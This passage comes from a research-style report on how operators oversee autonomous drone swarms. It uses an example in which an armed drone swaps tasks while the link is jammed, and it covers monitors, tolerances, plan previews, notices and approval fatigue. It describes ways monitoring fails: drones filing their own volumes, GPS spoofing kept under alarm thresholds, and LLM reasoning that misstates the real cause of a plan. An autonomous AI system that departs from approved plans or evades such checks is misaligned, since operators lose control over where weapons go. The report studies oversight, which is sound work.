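A military version of this procedure would catch the swap. Drone 3 would leave its volume around the crossing soon after minute 15 and become nonconforming, even if nobody had told the monitor that the drone was armed. But the procedure would fail if the drones could file their own new volumes, because Drone 3 would then conform to a declaration its operator had never seen. U-space service providers may also change an authorisation, but operators must comply with the changes and so have to know about them. The drones could instead record new volumes for coordination among themselves and leave the operator's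 approved volumes unchanged.

### Checking rules as the mission unfolds

A monitor can check more than position. In runtime verification, software checks a running system against precisely stated conditions. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) writes these conditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. A rule for the three drones might be that a drone must be climbing within ten seconds of losing its link. A plan distance could not express this rule, because it concerns how one event follows another.

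*Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues, 2024) combines checks before and during a mission. Before launch, the method translates the plan into a formal diagram and searches it for mistakes, such as two vehicles that would each wait for the other to finish or would both try to pick up the same object.

In one approach, each vehicle receives a set of prohibitions along with its plan, and software checks for violations during the mission. The argument for this is that a correct plan is not enough, because a vehicle may detect a forbidden area correctly and still drive in if the area has nothing to do with its goal. An earlier version reported violations only after they had happened and left a person to respond. The newer version is meant to predict a violation and react before it occurs.

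To predict a violation, the software must estimate where the vehicle will be. Ideally it uses the vehicle's own waypoints. If those are unavailable, it projects the current course and speed forward over a time that the designer chooses. Suppose a drone is flying towards Zone Z from 500 metres away at 20 metres per second. A 20-second projection covers only 400 metres, so the software gives no warning. Extending the projection to 30 seconds covers 600 metres and triggers a warning, but the warning is false if the drone's route turns away 300 metres before the zone.

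### Setting a tolerance

Every measure needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the plan that the system ignores. A small tolerance causes false alarms from gusts and sensor errors, while a large one delays real alarms.

An invented example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose ordinary wind and GPS error scatter a drone around its route in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and software checks its position once a second for 30 minutes. Suppose also that a faulty compass would make the drone drift sideways at 5 metres per second.

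| Tolerance | Checks that raise a false alarm in 30 minutes | Time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | About 82 | 8 seconds |
| 60 metres | About 5 | 12 seconds |
| 80 metres | About 0.1 | 16 seconds |

Doubling the tolerance from 40 to 80 metres removes nearly all the false alarms but delays detection by eight seconds. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on where the drone is. If the route runs 100 metres from Zone Z, an alarm at 80 metres leaves four seconds before the drone crosses the boundary. Over open country, even 200 metres might be fine. It makes sense to use a tighter tolerance near a limit.

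False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the compass fails in one mission out of 20, a tolerance of 80 metres produces about two false alarms for every real one, and a tolerance of 60 metres produces about a hundred. Gusts also last several seconds, so one gust may trip several checks in a row. A designer can require the drone to stay outside the tolerance for, say, five seconds before the alarm sounds, which prevents false alarms from brief gusts but delays every real alarm by nearly five seconds.

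Fritz and McIlraith accepted false alarms so that their monitor would not miss a case where the plan was no longer the best. They prove that whenever the monitor lets a plan continue, that plan is still the best available, provided that the information about the situation is correct. But in 340 of the 684 cases where the monitor triggered replanning because an alternative seemed better, the old plan turned out to still be the best. The monitor evaluates alternatives partly by optimistic estimates, so some that look better turn out to be worse or cannot reach the goal. This rate of false alarms is tolerable when a computer does the extra work, but it would be much harder to accept if each alarm went to a person.

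In Mondal and colleagues' method, any late action triggers a quick test of whether the vehicles can still meet in time, and the plan changes only if they cannot. Military designers could treat task swaps the same way, with every swap triggering a check of whether the drones differ in ways the operator cares about, such as whether one is armed.

Choosing a tolerance is harder when there is an enemy, because an attacker who knows the tolerance can stay within it. False GPS signals that shift a drone's apparent position by a metre every few seconds might pull it off its route without ever triggering an alarm set to 80 metres, because the autopilot would keep correcting the apparent error. Comparing GPS with an independent source, such as camera images matched to a map, would help more than a tighter tolerance.

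All of these checks also need the approved plan and the vehicles' true state in the same place. After minute 12, the drones have both, but the operator has only the plan. At minute 15, onboard software could calculate that the plan distance was 8 and that an armed drone was heading for Area B, but the operator would find out only when a message got through.

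## How can an interface show possible and actual departures?

While the enemy is jamming the link, no display can show the operator that Drone 3 has left for Area B. But a better preview could have shown before launch that a new radar would probably make Drones 2 and 3 swap tasks, and a notice could give the reason for the swap as soon as the link came back.

### Previewing a range of outcomes

Software can show a range of possible executions using Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the plan through a simulator hundreds of times with different values for things nobody can predict, such as the wind or how long a search will take. Counting the results gives an estimate of how often each outcome will occur.

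Here are invented results for 1,000 runs of the three-drone mission. The designers assumed that a radar would appear in one in five missions.

| Outcome | No radar (800 runs) | Radar on the route to Area B (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone does its approved task | 776 (97%) | 50 (25%) |
| Drones 2 and 3 swap tasks | 8 (1%) | 130 (65%) |
| A task goes undone | 16 (2%) | 20 (10%) |

The drones swap in 138 runs, or about 14%, but that figure depends heavily on the guess about how often a radar appears. If a radar appeared in half of all missions, the drones would swap in 33% of them. The percentages within each column do not depend on the guess, so they are more useful when an enemy decides whether to switch the radar on. "If a radar appears here, expect the armed drone over Area B" is also easier to act on than "14% chance of a swap".

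The simulation can miss rare outcomes. An outcome that happens in one of 1,000 missions on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs. No number of runs will produce an event that the designers left out of the simulator.

Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed screens of this kind for future spacecraft that plan for themselves. Operators state how much quantities such as a task's duration or power use might vary. The software runs the simulations, groups the resulting plans by the goals they achieve and the problems they meet, and displays the likelihood of each group. If an operator edits the plan, the screen highlights the differences from the previous version to help the operator notice side effects.

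If the software grouped the drones' missions by completed tasks, it would put the swap together with the approved plan, because both get the areas searched and the crossing watched. An operator who cares about the armed drone needs the missions grouped by where that drone goes.

*Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype display for the Perseverance rover that showed how often each activity failed across many simulated runs, how often activities overlapped and whether they changed order. Preliminary results suggested that the display made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. However, an operator can become more confident without getting better at predicting what the scheduler will do.

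### Drawing branches and marking what may change

A preview can also draw the contingency rules as branches beside the main route. For example, a dashed line from Area B could show the way home after a lost link. To avoid clutter, the display could show a branch only when the operator selects a point on the route. It could also highlight any branch that breaks a limit or contains an odd value. A warning about any taxi speed above 30 knots would have flagged the 155-knot taxi command in the Global Hawk's contingency plan.

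The operator also needs to know which parts of the preview are fixed and which may change. Perseverance's planning tool lets operators fix an activity's timing by shrinking its start window until it "pins" the activity to one moment. A pinned activity stays at the time shown in the preview, while any other activity may move within its window.

A military preview could do the same for tasks. Drone 3's icon at Crossing C could show a closed padlock if the operator had bound the drone to that task, and an open one if the drone was free to trade the task. An operator who saw an open padlock on the only armed drone would have a reason to ask where else that drone might go.

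### How Perseverance's operators preview a flexible day

Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, describe the tools that operators on Earth use with the rover's onboard planner:

1. Operators enter activities in a planning tool called COCPIT, with their time windows and the order in which they must happen.
2. A scheduling program called Copilot, which uses the same underlying algorithms as the rover, places the activities on a timeline.
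3. A tool called Crosscheck shows how Copilot built the schedule and explains why any activity did not fit.
4. A simulator built from the rover's real flight software plays through the day, including the rescheduling. It starts from the condition that the rover last reported.
5. After the rover sends back its data, a dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day. Another program copies the approved plan and changes the times to match what happened. The team calls this copy the "as-run" plan.

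Crosscheck is the most unusual of these because it explains why an activity is missing from the preview. The cause may be another activity that the scheduler placed much earlier. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains that Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority part of the list and keeps halving the range until it finds the first step at which the activity no longer fits. For a plan with 100 activities, this takes about seven reruns.

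Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of conflicting conditions. It tests conditions one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and in realistic plans it has never needed more than three. The operator gets a short note, which might explain that an activity has to wait for another to end, but that its own start window will have closed by then.

Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which the rover's science planners tried the tool. The planners could usually work out what to change from the notes alone. Some terms confused people without a scheduling background, and users could not make sense of the rest of the display until they knew that Copilot places activities in order of priority.

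An explanation tool for drones would need to answer a similar question, such as why Drone 2 did not fly around the radar. In the drones' auction, the answer would be that the swap scored 30 points more than keeping the approved tasks. An operator could disagree with that reasoning, which is much harder with only a map.

### Why the team stopped simulating every outcome

The Perseverance team first intended to simulate a wide range of possible days and deal with the bad ones before approving a plan, an approach that Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call "simulate the multiverse" in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*. The tools for it were still prototypes when Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) wrote *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*. The team now simulates only the most likely day and reacts to problems as they arise.

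One simulated day is a good enough guide to what the rover will do, even if a few activities happen in a different order, because operators restrict the rover through time windows, required orderings and limits on overlap. They also don't allow plans that could lead to very different days, such as one where the rover might drill a rock instead of making a planned drive.

The team was even more restrictive at first. In the first plans, activities could stretch, shrink or start early but had to keep their order, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025). The team allowed reordering and optional activities later, once the operators trusted the system.

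Military designers could copy this approach by forbidding armed and unarmed drones to trade tasks with each other. A single preview would again show the operator where the weapon will be. If designers allow these trades, they have a much stronger reason to show the operator several outcomes.

### What Perseverance's operators found hard

The planner isn't built to find the best schedule, and Hazelrig and colleagues say operators could be surprised by how "dumb" it was. Experienced operators expected it to make the choices they would have made, such as running an activity later in the day to save energy on heating. The team taught them to expect that nine times out of ten an activity would start as early as they had allowed, even if that wasted energy. A rule of thumb like this may do more than another screen to help an operator predict what the vehicle will do.

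Heating was harder to understand. Limits in the rover's software and hardware forced the engineers to add workarounds that the operators could not see, so the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics. The team used automation to remove some of these difficulties. According to Chien, if an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of slack, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. Operators then don't have to learn the details of the flight software, but the plan contains an activity they did not ask for.

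The team also used three different models of the rover's power and never reconciled them. The ground model underestimates the available energy, so the rover often runs optional activities that the model predicted it would not have energy for. This departure is usually welcome. Waldram quotes a scientist who was pleased that the rover had filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. But operators learn to discount a preview that is consistently wrong in one direction, which could be dangerous when the battery really is low.

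By late January 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since the change involved the new system. Six concerned activity failures. Contributing causes included the inconsistent power models and a ground model with the wrong rules for which activities could overlap. The team found far more problems on the ground than on the rover, and none made the team go back to the old way of working.

Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than writing the software. More than 150 staff took part in over ten hours of training, split into seven sessions. For about six months, an expert on the planner sat with the operators to interpret its behaviour and prepare the as-run plan. An armed force would find it hard to supply such an expert to every operator in the field.

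### Comparing the mission with the approved plan

The as-run plan records what happened in the same format as the approved plan, so operators can see the differences without learning a new display. Engineers also use it to start the next simulation from what the rover actually did. Under the old system, the approved plan was a good enough record of the day, but Connell and colleagues say the rover's schedule can now differ greatly from the one on the ground.

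Castano and colleagues warn that a record of completed tasks can look normal while a part is failing. If a motor starts to draw too much power, the planner may hide the problem by dropping or moving other work to compensate. They propose selecting the simulated runs that most resemble the rover's actual day and comparing them with it. If the rover did the expected tasks but used much more power than in those runs, operators know to investigate.

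The designers tested mockups of their tools over several days with spacecraft operators, who managed an imaginary spacecraft touring Neptune and its moon Triton. They report that the operators could command the spacecraft and confidently interpret its decisions. The test is encouraging, but it used mockups, and the designers judged the result themselves.

### The OPS-USERS schedule comparison display

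An operator with a working link can also judge a change before it happens. In OPS-USERS, the MIT system for directing aircraft and boats, a button on the map screen turns green and flashes when the software finds a plan that passes its 10% threshold for improvement. Pressing the button opens the schedule comparison tool, which Cummings and colleagues describe.

The tool displays three schedules side by side:

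- The current schedule, in grey, is the one the vehicles are following.
- The working schedule, in blue, is the one the operator is editing. It starts as a copy of the proposed schedule.
- The proposed schedule, in green, is the software's latest suggestion.

Each plan appears as a shape that fills with colour. A grid in the upper half shows how much ground the vehicles will search. Below it, a ladder shows the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the plan includes. The best plan has the fullest shape. Designers call this a configural display because it combines several numbers into one figure, so the operator can compare plans at a glance without remembering or calculating anything.

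The operator can also test a change before accepting it. When the operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle marked "assign", the software looks for a plan that includes it. If it finds one, the blue shape changes. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or higher-priority tasks prevent it, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts the working or the proposed schedule, or cancels and keeps the current one.

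Cummings and colleagues compared nine people who regularly used the tool as instructed with a simulated "obedient" operator who accepted every proposal. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. Their teams found up to 50% more targets and covered up to 30% more ground, though they destroyed no more hostile targets. This shows that people using such a display can improve some results by changing the planner's proposals. It is weaker evidence that the shapes themselves helped, because nobody tested the same task with a different display and the comparison left out 22 participants who had not worked with the planner as instructed.

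The shapes also don't show the kind of departure that matters in the drone example. The swap completes the same tasks as the approved plan, so the two shapes would be equally full. To detect the swap, the operator would have to notice the armed drone's icon on the map.

### How IMPACT shows whether a play is on track

*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* describes IMPACT, a play-based control station. In tests, operators used it to defend a simulated military base. Operators can leave most of a play's details to the software, so the software has to report whether the play is working.

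IMPACT compares measures of each play in progress, such as arrival time and fuel, with the software's expected values. It uses colour to distinguish values in the normal range from those that have drifted. An operator with six plays under way can ignore the normal ones and look into a play whose vehicles are running late.

This suits an operator who thinks in goals, but it has the same limitation as the OPS-USERS shapes. A play to watch Crossing C would still appear on track after the swap, since a drone would be there on time. A designer could fix this by adding "carries a weapon" to what the software expects of the vehicle at the crossing.

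### Automation surprise and mode annunciation

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and it can switch between them by itself. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener observed that pilots in highly automated cockpits tended to ask what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Researchers call the experience behind those questions automation surprise.

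Aircraft cockpits show possible and actual mode changes partly through mode annunciation. A strip at the top of the pilot's main display names the active modes and the "armed" modes, which will take over when some condition occurs. When a mode changes, the display typically draws a box around the new name for about ten seconds.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the mode that sets a descent rate. The entry would then have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep. The display showed the angle as "-3.3" and the descent rate as "-33". Airbus later changed it to show the descent rate in full.

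Operators may not read even a clear label. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 20 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while a device tracked their eyes. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely but often failed to notice when the automation changed mode.

A display for uncrewed vehicles could label each one with its current mode, such as "approved plan", "plan changed on board" or "lost-link rule". It could also name the rule that will take over next and the event that will trigger it. That might have helped the Global Hawk crew who sent the wrong command because they didn't know what the missed-landing logic required. An important departure should also trigger a separate notice, because the 747 study suggests that a changed label is not enough.

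*FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality headset interface that shows operators the drones above a model of the site, along with mission and safety data, and lets them switch between supervising the fleet and flying a drone by hand. Six experienced drone pilots tried it in a simulated building inspection with up to 15 drones, and it made the changes of control mode clearer to them. Six pilots are too few to show whether it would prevent errors.

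### Do explanations help operators?

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a model in 2014 for deciding what an automated assistant should display. It is called the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, and it has three levels:

| Level | What the display covers | For the drone swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goals, actions and plans | Drone 3 is flying to Area B |
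| 2 | The reasoning behind them | A radar appeared on Drone 2's route |
| 3 | Expected results and uncertainty | Drone 3 should finish the search in about 20 minutes |

Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the levels in 2016. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an assistant recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. They completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the assistant lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Someone who always took the first choice would have been right in 62.5% of the missions.

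Participants made better decisions as the display added levels, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also trusted the assistant more and found it easier to use. These results are good evidence for including reasons and predictions in a notice, at least when the operator has time to read them and knows something the software does not.

Extra detail can make an interface less useful. In another 2016 experiment, Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while an assistant suggested changes of route. The suggestions were right 66% of the time. One group saw no reasons, a second saw reasons, and a third also saw how old the information behind each suggestion was. People who saw only the reasons performed better than those who saw none and were less likely to accept bad suggestions. Performance fell again when the age of the information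 was added. The age is relevant, so the problem may be that participants had to work out what it implied. A notice that reads "the radar may have moved since" might work better than one that gives only a time.

### Language-model interfaces and swarms

Researchers have begun to use large language models to turn an operator's sentence into a plan for several drones. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes an interface that proposes a plan and waits for the operator to confirm it. The operator sees a short summary and can open the model's full reasoning and the code that the drones will run. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because of a gust of wind unknown to the model, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan.

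*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that lets operators check a plan in stages. They can correct how the software identifies what is on the map, then how it divides up the mission, and then which drone gets which part. During the mission, a separate monitor checks that the drones meet timing requirements and stay coordinated. Checking in stages should make mistakes easier to find, since an operator who sees only the final routes may not notice that the software misidentified a school as a warehouse.

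*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that a language model can produce different swarm behaviour from the same input. The preview must therefore show the exact plan that the drones will receive. If the system generates the plan again after approval, the mission may depart from the preview before take-off. The model's written reasoning may sound sensible without being the real cause of the plan. The code is more reliable evidence, but few operators could check it under pressure.

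It is also unclear how many errors operators would catch. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), software turned a one-sentence command into search routes for up to five simulated drones, and the interface displayed the waypoints before dispatch. Eleven missions failed. In five, the software placed no waypoint near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software did not report it. An operator checking the waypoints might have prevented some of the first five failures, if the gap was obvious, but none of the other six. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have caught any of the errors.

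### What a useful notice contains

Wiener's three questions and Chen's three levels overlap closely, and together they cover most of what an operator needs to know about a departure.

The notice should first describe how the current plan differs from the one the operator approved. If the drones have replanned four times since approval, a comparison with the third version is of little use. The notice should then give the cause, and preferably what would have happened without the change. An operator can judge the change from "Drone 2 would have flown past the radar" but not from "plan optimised".

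Next, the operator needs to know whether the vehicles have broken any limits, which limit they are closest to breaking, and how long they have before it becomes a problem. A 41% battery charge may be plenty or barely enough, depending on the route home.

The notice should also predict what the vehicles will do if the operator does nothing, because operators are often busy and often do nothing. Finally, it should state whether the vehicles need a reply, and by when. The rules for fresh approval determine whether the vehicles should ask for one.

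### When dozens of things change at once

One event can cause many departures. Suppose 12 drones are searching a valley when a radar appears, and the software reroutes nine of them, shifts the times of 22 tasks and sends an armed drone to an area meant for an unarmed one. If the interface showed 32 separate notices, the operator would have trouble spotting the one about the armed drone, which matters most.

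*UAV-SwarmAgent* raises a similar problem with reports of possible incidents. Even when a system finds the incident, the operator may have dozens of images to inspect. The paper suggests ranking the reports, merging neighbouring images into one and letting the operator adjust how confident the software must be before it reports something. A display of departures could likewise merge the 32 changes into one notice headed "New radar", put the armed drone first and summarise the rest as "nine reroutes and 22 time changes, all within limits". The operator could open the list if it seemed worthwhile.

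Merging is risky because someone has to decide beforehand which changes are too important to put in the summary. If the designers forgot about weapons, the armed drone would be hidden among the 32. One safeguard is to let operators mark before launch what must always get its own line, just as they would lock a drone to a task.

The software can also leave out changes that cancel each other. If two drones swap tasks and swap back five minutes later, the mission again matches the approved plan, and the software can move the swap from the display to a log. It should still report the swap if something irreversible happened in the meantime, such as a strike or an armed drone passing over a town.

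### When the link is slow

A 600-character notice is about 4,800 bits. On a badly jammed link that carries 100 bits per second, it would take 48 seconds to send, and the link might fail partway.

The drones can send much less if the ground station already holds the approved plan and a list of standard messages. In the three-drone mission, two bits can identify each drone's task, so all three tasks take six. A time in minutes takes eight bits, codes for the reason and the type of change take four each, a code for any broken limit takes three, and the three battery levels take 21 together. The total is 46 bits, which the link could carry in half a second. Error checking and encryption would add to that, but the message would still be short. The ground station would then generate the full notice.

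This works only if the drones and the station have the same plan and the same codes. If the station has an older version of the plan, "task 2" might refer to the crossing in the drones' version and Area B in the station's. Each message should therefore include the plan's version number. The method also can't describe anything without a code, so the drones need a way to send "other" and follow it with details when the link improves.

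If even 46 bits are too many, the drones could send only the six bits that identify their tasks. Those would tell the operator that Drone 3 was over Area B, and the reason could be sent later.

### When the report arrives late

Perseverance's operators always receive its reports after a delay. The rover sends a record of what it has done and a prediction for the rest of its schedule, and the ground tools use both to reconstruct the day. The record includes the time of each event, so operators don't mistake a drive from that morning for one in progress.

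Drone operators are used to live displays, so a late report can easily mislead them. Suppose the link returns at minute 31 and the station displays "Drones 2 and 3 have swapped tasks" without a time. The operator may think the swap has just happened and order the drones to reverse it. If Drone 3 has almost finished searching Area B, the order would waste that search and send Drone 2 towards the radar.

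Each report should carry two times, when the event happened and when the station received the report. After a long silence, the display should show the vehicles' present state first, with the history below it. Otherwise, if queued messages arrive out of order, the operator might mistake the last one to arrive for the most recent. The vehicles' clocks also have to be right, and they may not be if they take the time from GPS and an enemy is sending false signals.

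Orders can go out of date too. If the operator replies to a plan that the drones have since changed, the drones could carry out an instruction that no longer makes sense. A plan version number on each order would let them detect this and send their latest plan before acting, but an order to stop an attack should take effect whatever version it carries.

### A notice for the drone swap

With these points in mind, the operator of the three drones might see the following when the link returns at minute 31:

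> Received at minute 31. The drones swapped tasks at minute 15, while the link was down.
>
> **Changed:** ARMED Drone 3 is searching Area B, and unarmed Drone 2 is watching Crossing C. You approved the reverse.
>
> **Why:** A radar appeared on Drone 2's route to Area B.
>
> **Limits:** No limits were broken and no weapon was used. The closest limit is Drone 2's battery, now at 41%. Drone 2 must start home at 34%, at about minute 38.
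>
> **Next:** Drone 3 will finish Area B at about minute 36 and fly home. From minute 38, no drone will be watching the crossing.
>
> **Reply:** You don't need to reply. You can send Drone 3 to the crossing when it finishes.

The word "armed" comes before the drone's number because it is the reason the operator might object. The prediction also shows that the crossing will soon be unwatched, which the operator might not have thought to ask about. Sending Drone 3 there would return it to the task the operator approved.

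"Not required" is correct under the approved limits because none of them barred an armed drone from Area B. An operator who would have refused the swap learns of it 16 minutes later, when the search is nearly over.

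## How well do operators handle repeated requests for approval?

With a working link, the three drones could have asked the operator before they swapped tasks, and an operator who cares where the armed drone goes might want to be asked. But every request distracts the operator from other work, and people may stop reading requests that come too often, which is known as approval fatigue. In the experiment closest to this situation, fewer than a third of the participants answered the requests consistently.

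### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied how the rate of requests affects an operator. The study used OPS-USERS, the MIT system in which the operator approves a list of tasks and the vehicles divide the work. Each of the 31 participants supervised a simulated helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. They had to find moving targets, decide which were hostile, and approve attacks while answering messages from a simulated command centre.

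After about half an hour of training, each participant completed three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. Each prompt combined the display's green button with a sound. The software could usually find a slightly better plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held most of these back to keep the rate of prompts steady.

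Only nine participants consistently reviewed plans when the software prompted them. The other 22 either largely ignored the prompts or answered some of them.

Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and worsened the whole system's results. Participants who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly at times of their own choosing worked harder and got less out of the vehicles. Those who worked with the planner performed better and were less busy, but answering the prompts may not have been the cause, because more capable participants may have found it easier to keep up. According to Clare and colleagues, about 35% of participants said in surveys that the planner frustrated them.

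The journal's next issue carried a two-page correction, *Erratum* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), to the 2010 paper. Readers who rely on the paper's exact figures should check the correction.

One study measured workload as the share of time a participant spent on tasks such as identifying targets or reviewing plans. Earlier research had found that performance can fall sharply when this share exceeds 70%. Suppose each review takes 15 seconds and the rest of the job fills 30% of an operator's time. More than 96 reviews an hour would then push the operator past 70%.

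| Time between prompts | Time spent on reviews | Total busy time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 45 seconds | 33% | 63% |
| 120 seconds | 13% | 43% |

The nine who answered the prompts stayed well below the threshold. They were busy 44% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the three rates. This measure leaves out time spent just watching the map, so it understates how much attention the job required.

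### Did the reviews improve the plans?

In the 2012 comparison by Cummings and colleagues, the obedient operator was one person who completed 27 sessions, nine at each rate, and accepted every plan, generally within half a second. The nine other operators changed about 30% of the plans, usually slightly.

| Result | The nine, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every rate, and up to 50% better |
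| Ground searched | Up to 30% more at the two faster rates, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

This pattern fits the software's strengths and limits. It planned each vehicle's search only four waypoints ahead, so it tended to overlook distant areas. People were better at judging where a target might be hiding and when to search a place again. Tracking depended on fast calculation, and the software already kept track of targets between 79% and 99% of the time. Reviewing plans could do little to improve attacks, because the armed drone automatically followed any target the operator had labelled hostile and waited for permission to fire.

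Approval also causes delay even when the person adds no judgement. With the obedient operator, new tracking and attack tasks still had to wait for the next approval, and the vehicles probably searched in the meantime. They covered more ground with prompts every 120 seconds than with prompts every 30 seconds, so the longer wait changed what they did without anyone deciding that they should search more.

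### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers chose the nine participants after collecting the data, partly because they had performed better than the other 22. The results therefore show what the most cooperative participants could do, not what a typical operator would do. The nine also played more video games than average, and none had military experience, so the encouraging results came from a group that excluded the people who most resembled serving operators. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles.

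The comparison also combines the effects of changing plans and adding search tasks. The obedient operator never changed a plan or added a search task. The nine could do both, so some of their extra targets may have come from search tasks they added without being prompted. If so, the experiment is good evidence for letting operators direct the search but weaker evidence for asking them to approve each new plan. A third group that could add search tasks but had to accept every plan would have separated the two effects.

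Because the enemy could not destroy any vehicles, a careless approval could waste time or lose a target, but it could not send an aircraft into a missile's range. Higher stakes might make operators read more carefully, or take so long over each plan that it went out of date.

Ten-minute sessions are also too short to show ordinary fatigue. If most participants left at least one prompt unanswered in ten minutes, it is reasonable to worry about how operators would perform over an eight-hour shift, but the experiment did not test that.

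### Letting operators set the rate

If a fixed rate suits some people badly, they could be allowed to change it. Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial that could set the time between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. All had used the system before, 16 in an earlier experiment and 13 in practice immediately beforehand. About a third had some military background. Each completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

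Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. They tended to move away from the extremes, but the starting rate still influenced where they ended up:

| Starting interval | Participants who never changed it | Average interval over the session | Median interval over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
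| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The intervals in the table exclude ten sessions in which participants turned the prompts off for at least part of the time. The averages for the two faster rates are much higher than the medians because a few people chose very long intervals, but the typical participant stayed at or near the starting rate. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect. It means that whoever chooses the default setting strongly influences how often operators are asked, even if operators can change it.

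The dial did keep workload even. In the earlier experiment, a shorter fixed interval had made participants busier, but with the dial, how busy they were and how busy they felt did not differ significantly between the three starting rates.

However, it did not improve overall performance, and starting with frequent prompts still did harm. Participants who began with prompts every 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time. Those who began with prompts every 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets.

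These differences are puzzling because the starting rate had no significant effect on how often, on average, participants opened a new plan. If people review plans equally often but do worse when prompts come faster, the prompts may be a distraction. Every sound interrupts the operator, even if the operator decides not to respond. The experiment cannot confirm this, and Clare and colleagues found no correlation between a participant's average prompting interval and performance.

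In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more frequent replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. No single replanning rate was best for the whole mission, so a commander would have to decide whether destroying or tracking targets mattered more.

Another option is to let operators change the planner's priorities, so that they don't have to reject plan after plan for the same reason. In an experiment in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, operators who could do this during the mission were more aware of the situation, but their mission performance was not significantly different.

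### What pilots missed in proposed actions

The MIT experiments measured whether people answered requests and how the missions turned out, but did not plant mistakes in the plans to see who would catch them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, came closer to testing this. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions (clearances). The automation would act on a clearance only if the pilot agreed, and every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene.

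Some of the conflicts were between goals in the clearance itself. In an invented example, the pilot might be told to slow down and also to reach a point sooner. Other conflicts arose because the automation would carry out a reasonable clearance in an inappropriate way. For example, the flight computer might meet a request for a lower altitude but also delete a speed limit the pilot wanted to keep.

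Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the system and partly to the difficulty of predicting its next action.

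The pilots were trained professionals and the system required their agreement, so the study is stronger evidence about scrutiny than the MIT experiments are. However, it covers only a single aircraft with a pilot on board, and the cockpit displays are from 25 years ago. A modern display that listed every effect of a clearance might help pilots catch more of the conflicts.

The drone swap resembles the kind of conflict that pilots were most likely to miss. Suppose the link had been working at minute 15 and the drones had sent the operator this request: "New radar on Drone 2's route. Approve plan to avoid it?" Avoiding the radar is a sensible goal, so a busy operator would probably approve. But the plan also moves the armed drone to Area B, and an operator who checks only whether the goal makes sense would approve the swap without noticing it.

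### Trust and plausible plans

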